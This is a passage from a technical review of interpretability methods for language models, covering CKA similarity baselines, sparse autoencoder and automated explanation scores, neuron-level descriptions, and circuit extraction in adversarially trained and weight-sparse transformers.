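The similarity between seeds can depend on how the models were trained. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), models that first learned part of an artificial grammar were more alike across 30 seeds than models trained on the full grammar from the start. Shi and colleagues found that linear autoencoders trained with plain gradient descent never reached a CKA of 0.99 with each other, but with weight decay or very small starting weights they reliably did, given enough data. A fair baseline therefore needs several seeds for each objective, with the same weight decay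 and the same size of starting weights.

Whether two representations differ by more than those of models trained with different seeds depends on the similarity measure. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those that varied least, until the result differed from the original by more than the difference between seeds. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the directions, by which point a probe's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With Procrustes distance, they had to delete about 85%, which lowered accuracy to 70%, and with PWCCA about 55%, which lowered it to 75%. But PWCCA also gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the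 same model.

### What a low or high score means

If two models trained with different objectives score clearly lower than two seeds of either objective, something about the training changed how that layer arranges those inputs. The cause could be the objective or anything that changed with it, such as the attention mask. The models may still contain the same information, because stretching the final representations and adjusting the unembedding matrix to compensate can lower CKA without changing any prediction. The distances between inputs may even have the same order in both models. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, two contrastive objectives (which train a model to bring related inputs together) produce the same ordering of all distances but a CKA below 1.

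If models trained with two different objectives score as similar to each other as models that differ only in random seed, their highest-variance directions are arranged in much the same way. Lower-variance directions could still differ, including those that store grammatical number or another property of interest. The BERT experiment shows that a representation can lose a lot of useful information before its CKA score falls noticeably.

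Neither result can show which model is easier to understand. The CKA score is the same whichever model comes first, so it can't rank them. Comparing each model with a third, well-understood one would only show which is more similar to it. Similarity to other models isn't a reliable sign of quality either. Umar and Laio (*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, 2026) trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples and found that the pairs with more similar representations didn't necessarily make better predictions on new data.

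## Do sparse autoencoder and automated explanation scores separate interpretable models from others?

Unlike a similarity score, which compares two models, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) score describes a single model. A high score is weak evidence that the model's representations split into features a person can name, although researchers often rely on it. Language models with random weights often score close to trained ones, and SAEs with partly random weights often score close to fully trained SAEs.

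### How researchers train an SAE

An SAE takes a representation x and computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder produces z, a long list of feature activations, and the function f sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds x by adding up one direction per active feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 times as many features as x has dimensions, which would be 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small. The number is this large because, under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This can work if only a few concepts occur at once.

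Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and simply keep the k largest activations for each token.

### How they score it

The usual reconstruction score is

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − mean of x‖²

An SAE can raise this score by activating more features per token, so researchers compare SAEs with the same number of active features. They also replace the original activation with x̂ and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises.

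Explained variance depends heavily on how evenly variance is spread across the directions in a model's activations. An SAE that captured only one of 100 directions would explain 1% of the variance if all the directions were equal, but 99% if that direction's singular value were 100 times larger than the others. A training objective that concentrates variance in a few directions can therefore make reconstruction look better even if people can't interpret the features.

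Researchers use sparse probing to check whether a single feature tracks a chosen concept, such as positive sentiment. They pick the feature whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then train a probe on that feature alone.

Causal editing tests whether features control separate facts. A researcher replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended attribute and success at keeping the others unchanged.

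An automated explanation score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a description written by a language model. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the feature. The score is its accuracy, and guessing would give about 0.5 because half of the passages activate the feature. Another version, fuzzing, marks tokens in each passage and asks which passages have the marks on the tokens that activate the feature. The oldest version, simulation, predicts the activation on every token and correlates the predictions with the real values, but it costs much more to run.

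A description can score well on these tests without being accurate. For example, if a feature responds only to the word "development" in economic news, the description "words about business" will still usually separate its passages from random ones.

### SAEs on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions and a control:

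| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights, before any training | Starting values |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

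The TopK SAEs had 32 active features per token and were trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and tested the descriptions by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions' reconstruction scores were also much closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

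A likely reason is that text is already sparse before a model processes it, since any given word is absent from most positions. Suppose the input to a layer is Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries and D holds the directions of the underlying features. A random weight matrix W turns this into

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can find them even though the model has learned nothing. The control lacks this structure because a word has no consistent vector there. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that a random MLP makes its inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

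Automated explanations can make the features of random models sound more sophisticated than they are. One feature in a random version of Pythia-6.9B responded to the word "small" in all three of its top examples. The language model that wrote the explanation said the feature responded to adjectives describing size, or nouns for things described by their size.

The main result has exceptions. Heap and colleagues report that random versions of small models such as Pythia-70M had relatively low explanation scores, and that the gap to the trained model narrowed as models grew. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that explanation scores separated trained from random models. GPT-2 Small is closer in size to Pythia-70M than to a model with 6.9 billion parameters, so the scores may separate trained from random models somewhat better at its size. But Heap and colleagues say the fuzzing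 results were similar for the trained and random versions of Pythia-160M, which has the same width as GPT-2 Small. In a separate study of transformers trained on chess games, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. This may be because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be sparse in the input the way a rare word is.

To detect the difference that explanation scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate a feature. If pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples, the measure is the entropy

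H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random models it tended to stay low.

High entropy combined with a high explanation score is stronger evidence that a feature is abstract than high entropy alone. Only the trained models had features with both, while the control's features had consistently high entropy but made no sense. A feature with low entropy can still be non-trivial. For example, a feature that responds to "bank" only when it means a riverbank has zero entropy but depends on context. This could bias a comparison of objectives. Voita, Sennrich and Titov found that masked models recover information about the current word in their top layers, while next-token models steadily lose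 it. A masked model's late features might therefore have lower entropy even if they used context just as much.

### Partly random SAEs on trained models

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They mainly used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a model about 20 times the size of GPT-2 Small. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the encoder. A second let the decoder's directions change but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder's directions and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. The table shows averages over three seeds for one type of SAE with 160 active features per token.

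| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder held near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results by comparing trained SAEs with the best baseline for each score. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The SAE with the fixed decoder came close to the trained SAEs on probing but did much worse on editing, and the one with the nearly fixed decoder did the reverse.

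The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per SAE, a gap that isn't significant could still be real. Some of the ties in editing are also weak evidence of a match. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE, trained or baseline, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other attribute intact and never change the intended one.

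The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can turn each direction a long way towards a real feature, even if it can't reach it. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The SAE with the completely fixed decoder is a better baseline because its directions can't move towards features at all. Its probing score of 0.69 is the best evidence that sparse probing is a poor measure of what an SAE has learned. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

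Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common, and a TopK SAE recovered 43%. Two language models could therefore have similar SAE scores because their common features are alike, even if they differ in rarer features that the SAEs miss.

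### Testing the model and testing the SAE

Heap and colleagues' experiment tests whether a score depends on what the language model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment tests whether it depends on what the SAE has learned. A study that uses SAEs to compare two training objectives needs both controls, as in this invented example with automated explanation scores:

| | Model A | Model B |
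|---|---|---|
| Trained model, trained SAE | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Re-randomised model, trained SAE | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Trained model, SAE with fixed random decoder | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Model A has the higher score, but a model with random weights of the same scale scores almost the same, and so does an SAE with a random decoder. Model B's score depends much more on the training of both the model and the SAE. This removes most of the reason for preferring A, though it doesn't prove that B is easier to understand.

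The re-randomised baseline copies the scale of each model's trained weights, so it can differ between two models with the same architecture, unlike a probe's untrained baseline. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 versions did, and suspect that weight scale is the reason. If two objectives produce weights of different scales, that difference alone could change the models' SAE scores.

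### What has to match when each model gets its own SAE

Activation scale matters most for SAEs that use the penalty λ‖z‖₁. Suppose a representation contains only one feature, in an amount *a* along a direction of length 1. The SAE's loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest when the activation z is a − λ/2, or zero if *a* is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of size 0.3 stays off. If another model has the same representations multiplied by ten, the feature has size 3 and its activation is 2.5 with the same λ. The second model's SAE will therefore use more features and reconstruct more of the variance. As with probes, dividing each model's activations by their average size corrects for this, provided a huge vector at the first position doesn't dominate the average. TopK SAEs avoid this problem because they don't need the penalty, but scale can still affect how fast they train.

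Researchers also need to give both SAEs the same number of features and the same number of active features per token. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries contain more specific features, which are easier to explain. They gave every SAE 64 times as many features as the model had dimensions, so their largest model also had the largest dictionary, which may account for some of the rise in explanation scores with model size. On Pythia-1B, however, an SAE with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active features per token reconstructed the activations much worse but had similar explanation scores. Testing a single sparsity level may also favour one model. For example, if one objective produces representations that combine about 20 features and the other about 60, a limit of 32 active features will hurt only the second. Korznikov and colleagues tested five levels,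 from 80 to 320 active features.

Both SAEs need to be trained on the same text, and on enough of it. When Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on Pythia-1B activations from 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion, its explained variance was much lower and its explanation scores fell sharply in later layers. With a masked model, researchers must also decide whether to mask any tokens. If they mask half, the SAE will probably use some features to represent the mask token, which a next-token model never receives as input.

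SAE scores vary between seeds. In Korznikov and colleagues' main setting, the standard deviation of the trained SAE's probing score across three seeds was 0.026, almost as large as its lead of 0.029 over the SAE with the fixed decoder. A comparison of objectives therefore needs several SAEs for each language model and several language models for each objective. These replicates would also help interpret results such as Elimadi's, where an SAE reconstructed the activations of an adversarially trained GPT-2 Small more easily than those of its control.

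### Scoring neurons instead

Researchers can avoid most of these choices by scoring the model's own MLP neurons. Individual neurons are natural units to study because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so rotating the hidden neurons generally changes the model's behaviour, whereas rotating the residual stream can leave it unchanged.

Bai and Ma's *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) was an early use of neuron scores to compare language models. They built a transformer-like architecture that encourages sparse activations and reported that automated explanations fitted its neurons better than the neurons of GPT-2-style models. They changed the architecture but kept next-token prediction, so their result doesn't show how a different objective would affect interpretability.

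In October 2026, when most researchers thought that neurons usually mixed unrelated concepts, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely a mistake caused by poor tools and flawed architectures. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is either a neuron's positive activations or its negative ones.

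The share of a model's neurons counted as interpretable depends heavily on the method. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Because the model hasn't changed, the increase comes from better tools and a different standard. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job for a neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose.

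A team comparing two objectives would therefore have to apply the same tools and definitions to both models, preferably without telling the judges which model each neuron came from. If the judges rated 500 neurons from each model and found about 70% interpretable, a gap of less than about six percentage points between the models could easily be sampling error.

Testing descriptions of neurons by how well they predict activations reduces the need to agree on what counts as one meaning. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As in other tests against random text, a vague description may be enough to pass. In a harder test, the judge predicted a neuron's strong activations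 token by token. Putting the predicted values into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This score depends on the neuron's effect on the model, so a description can't score well just by matching a passage's topic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, also looked at what neurons contribute to the output. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two contexts have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute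 unrelated concepts at different times, so their figure and Cammarata's measure different things.

Neurons may also compare well with SAE features for tracing circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits described with MLP neurons are as sparse as those described with SAEs. But not everyone accepts that neurons have clear meanings. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic, treats each neuron as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context. Model size could explain part of the disagreement. When Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, compared with 307,200 in GPT-2 XL, so results from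 large models may not carry over to GPT-2 Small.

When two models start from the same trained weights, researchers can compare them neuron by neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base versions this way and used the differences to find neurons behind hidden behaviours. The same approach could show what adversarial training changed in Elimadi's GPT-2 models. It won't work for models trained from different seeds, because few of their neurons have counterparts. For those, researchers can compare only overall figures, such as the share of neurons with descriptions that predict their effects. These figures leave out attention heads, which make up the whole of Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task.

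## Do simpler-looking representations come with simpler mechanisms?

A model's features can be easy to name even if the model combines thousands of them to produce one answer. Researchers measure how much of a model a single behaviour needs by extracting a circuit and counting its components or connections. Elimadi compared circuits in ordinary and adversarially trained copies of GPT-2 Small. This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether an objective that simplifies a model's representations also simplifies its mechanisms. Gao and colleagues tried to produce small circuits by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero.

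### How to extract a circuit and score its faithfulness

Elimadi treats GPT-2 Small as a network whose 156 nodes are the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Each of the network's 32,491 edges connects a component to a later one that reads its output.

Each test prompt has a clean and a corrupted version. The corrupted version of the Mary-and-John sentence swaps the names, which changes the right answer from Mary to John. To measure how much one edge matters, a researcher can run the clean prompt but send the corrupted value along that edge. Testing every edge this way is slow, so Elimadi used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates each edge's effect from the gradient of the model's answer, averaged over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

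The circuit of size k keeps the k edges with the largest estimated effects at their clean values. All the other edges carry corrupted values. If Y is the score of the right name minus the score of the other name, the circuit's faithfulness is

F(k) = [Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)] / [Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)]

This is the recovery formula that Jiang used for single activations, applied to a whole circuit. Suppose Y is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A circuit with Y = 2.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 90%. A circuit with Y = 0 scores both names equally, but its faithfulness is 50%. At 70% faithfulness, Y is 1.2, less than half the full model's lead of 3 for the right name.

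The formula compares only outputs. A circuit can score 100% and still reach the answer by a different route from the full model's.

### Adversarial training and GPT-2 Small

Elimadi first tried to train both models from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens, but the ordinary model chose the right name only 55.4% of the time, which left hardly any behaviour to explain. All the models in the final comparison therefore started from OpenAI's trained checkpoint. The six adversarial models differed in how far the attack could shift each token embedding (5–10% of a typical embedding's length) and in the weight of the adversarial loss. Elimadi used the most robust one for the main comparison. The ten-step attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary control, and both models chose the right name in more than 99% of 1,000 prompts.

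The adversarial model's representations looked simpler. Sparse autoencoders with the same number of features and the same sparsity reconstructed them with a mean squared error of 1.129, against 1.160 for the control. The gap is only 2.7%, but much larger than the variation between three autoencoder seeds. The error was still about 12% lower after Elimadi rescaled all the vectors to the same length, so smaller activations don't explain the gap.

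A change in the spectrum might explain the easier reconstruction. The decay exponent, averaged over layers, was 0.99 in the adversarial model and 0.92 in the control, so the adversarial model's variance was more concentrated, which by itself makes reconstruction easier. Elimadi treats the exponent as separate evidence of simpler representations, but the exponent and the reconstruction results may reflect the same change.

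The adversarial model also used fewer features on the task. It had 1,196 active autoencoder features at the names and the final position, compared with 1,612 in the control. In the adversarial model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total estimated effect on the answer, compared with 343 in the control. But those 276 were a slightly larger share of the active features (23%, compared with 21%), so the effect was not concentrated in a smaller fraction of them.

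The circuits were not uniformly smaller. This table gives the smallest tested number of edges that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Control | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi doesn't count a circuit as faithful below 85%. At that threshold, the simpler representations didn't reduce the number of edges. Active features fell from about 1,600 to 1,180 across the seven models as robustness increased, but every model needed 1,000 edges except one, which needed 2,000. The adversarial model needed fewer edges than the control only at 90% and 95%, where it needed a quarter and an eighth as many, respectively.

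### How much weight the edge counts can bear

Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes, and above 512 edges each size is about twice the one before. The tie at 85% therefore means only that both models crossed that level between 512 and 1,000 edges. If faithfulness rose steadily with size, the true ratio could be from 2 to nearly 8 at 90%, and from 4 to 16 at 95%.

Faithfulness didn't rise steadily, however:

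| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial model | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 edges, the two circuits differ in faithfulness by only 0.04. The control's curve is almost flat from there to 8,000 edges, so a small difference in faithfulness produces a large difference in the number of edges needed. The adversarial model's curve reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges and then drops to 0.92 at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% faithfulness at every larger size, the adversarial model would need 8,000 edges and the control 16,000, a ratio of 2 instead of 8. The fourfold gap at the 90% threshold would remain.

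That gap doesn't seem to be specific to one adversarial model, since all six reached 90% with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. In a second pair, trained on a different collection of web text, the adversarial model needed 1,000 edges to reach 90% and 2,000 to reach 95%, while the control needed 4,000 and 8,000. But the six adversarial models share a single control, and Elimadi didn't measure how much another ordinary run would differ from it. The control's advantage at 70% is less consistent, because the adversarial model in the second pair needed fewer edges at that level too.

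Every model also inherited its circuit from the same checkpoint, so the experiment shows how a billion tokens of adversarial training altered an existing circuit. A model trained adversarially from the start might develop a different one.

The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty, because Elimadi extracted each circuit once, from 200 prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated such extractions on 100 resampled sets of prompts, using GPT-2 Small and two Llama models. On average, two circuits for the same model and task shared 56% of their combined edges. Méloux et al. tentatively suggest a minimum of 80% for calling a circuit stable. GPT-2 Small's circuits varied less than the Llama models'.

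Part of this instability comes from the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested a variant of EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and other models, and found circuits at least as stable as those from standard EAP-IG and about as faithful. It also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, and recommends extracting them separately. Elimadi's 200 prompts mix two orders of the names, so the edge counts may combine two partly separate circuits.

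A circuit's size can be stable even if its edges aren't, since two circuits could share few edges and both have about 1,000. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied ordinary and weight-sparse transformers that predict the next step of a proof. Circuits from the two kinds of model overlapped a lot when compared by their attention heads, but sometimes hardly more than chance when compared by groups of connections. The overlap in heads also fell sharply when ties between equally ranked heads were broken at random. The order of circuit sizes was more reliable, and stayed the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on models that differed in their earlier training. Repeating Elimadi's edge counts on resampled prompts would show whether those counts are equally reliable.

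Adversarial training might also make circuits easier to find without making them smaller. EAP-IG relies on gradients, and a model trained to resist small shifts in its embeddings probably responds to them more smoothly. Gradients would then estimate each edge's effect more accurately, and the most important edges would rank higher. The control may have an equally small circuit that EAP-IG misses. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small, so ranking both models' edges without gradients is feasible.

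The result of Elimadi's second task is inconclusive. A sentence gives the year something began, and the model has to complete a later year. The adversarial model again needed fewer edges to reach 95% (2,000 against 8,000), while both models reached 90% with 256. But the adversarial model was worse at the task. It gave valid years 0.44 more probability than invalid ones, compared with 0.67 for the control. F doesn't reflect this difference because it divides by each model's own range, so the adversarial model's circuit may be smaller because it does less. Elimadi doesn't count the result as evidence for the main claim.

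### Training models to have small circuits

Any change in circuit size was a side effect in Elimadi's experiment, but Gao and colleagues aimed for small circuits directly. They start with a GPT-2-style transformer whose weights can all be nonzero, then set a growing share of them to zero over the first half of training. They also make the activations sparse by keeping only the largest quarter at many points in the model. The aim is a model with many more neurons, each connected to only a few dozen others (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025).

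They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

Gao and colleagues extracted circuits by learning an on/off switch for every node. Their nodes are much smaller than Elimadi's. Each is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or an individual place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token, and counted its edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining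 nodes.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. These parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model. The circuit for counting nested brackets is harder to isolate because its six main channels have 283 such connections.

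The sixteenfold reduction in circuit size is measured in edges and averaged over the 20 tasks. Removing a circuit from the otherwise intact model badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Longer training generally improved the predictions but made the circuits larger, so a model can look more interpretable just because it was trained for less time.

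A circuit in a sparse model also needn't match the one an ordinary model uses for the same task. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to use sparse attention and found that the new model's attention connections matched the original's more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the ordinary model predicted. They describe these results as preliminary.

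### A circuit for a nonsense task

Low error on a task doesn't show that a circuit works the way the full model does. Drori showed this in a 2026 replication, done in the Anthropic Fellows Program with models trained on simple stories. The replication mostly reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

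Drori then invented a task that no language model would have learned, which was to predict "is" after a sentence opening with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. Pruning only selects which nodes to keep, without changing any weights, yet it found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but pruning can evidently assemble a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

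Pruning had a similar effect on real tasks. One node separated questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the full one. In another circuit, the full model's attention head attended strongly to the name, while the pruned version spread its attention evenly over all the words. The pruned head still worked because its remaining channels responded almost only to names.

This also explains why so many of Drori's circuits failed on sentences with two names of the same gender. A circuit could predict the pronoun that matched the first name or the one that didn't match the second. Both rules work when the genders differ, as they did in the sentences used for pruning, but the second rule always fails when the genders are the same. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Some of the resulting circuits followed the first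 rule and many followed the second, although the model and settings were the same.

Such small circuits can succeed partly because of normalisation. Removing nodes makes the final vector shorter, and the model's last normalisation step then scales it up more than usual. A few nodes that contribute only a little to the right answer in the full model can therefore determine the answer in the pruned one. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this correction isn't enough.

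Drori also replaced removed nodes with zeros, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, so Gao and colleagues' circuits may be better than Drori's. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits also fall short of a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values from randomly chosen text instead of its average.

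These criticisms all concern the pruning method, so they don't settle whether sparse training itself simplifies a model's mechanisms. Better pruning might yield larger circuits in both kinds of model, with the same gap in size between them.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) examined a related question with better controls and found that pruning did not make circuits smaller. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image-recognition transformers, then trained them further to recover accuracy. Zhang compared equally faithful circuits, which had to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and limited normalisation to keep it from amplifying the remaining nodes. On average, circuits contained 15.0% of the original model's nodes and 15.6–15.9% of the pruned models' nodes. Without the limit on normalisation, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller.

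Zhang's pruned circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole model had fewer. Gao and colleagues also counted weights, so some of their sixteenfold difference may have the same cause. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Drori counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits in the sparse models. Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning after training only removes weights from an existing computation.

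Small circuits can also be incomplete. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 story prompts from a model of this kind. The circuits had 20 neurons each and, on average, reproduced the full model's probability for the next word almost exactly. But in five of the 16 cases, deleting the circuit from the full model left more than a fifth of that probability intact, whereas someone who knew only the circuit would have expected the prediction to disappear. This suggests that other neurons could produce the same prediction.

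### Explaining individual weights

Researchers can avoid the problems with pruning by removing one weight at a time and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, without first choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, found the places in ordinary training text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One rule might be "the current token is *import* or *from*".

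To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and measured how much of the damage this avoided:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They then kept the weight only where the rule didn't apply, and called the result the inverse. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only at *import* and *from* leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The limit on text excludes rules that are always true, which would otherwise get a perfect score.

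The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed when tested on text not used to write the rules. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten separate samples.

| Model | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
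| Pythia-70M, ordinary, mixed text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for the sparse models, which matches neither column.)

Drori's two models provide the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero and need no explanation. If that also holds in its MLPs, fewer than two of every 100 MLP weights lack a reliable rule, compared with more than 98 in the ordinary model. Despite the shared architecture, though, the ordinary model probably predicts text better.

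Individual weights also have larger effects in sparse models, which makes the effects easier to measure. Removing one weight from an ordinary model often changes the loss so little that noise can determine the score. The sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. Their percentages vary by as much as 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking of the models being compared was the same with all four rule-writing models they tried.

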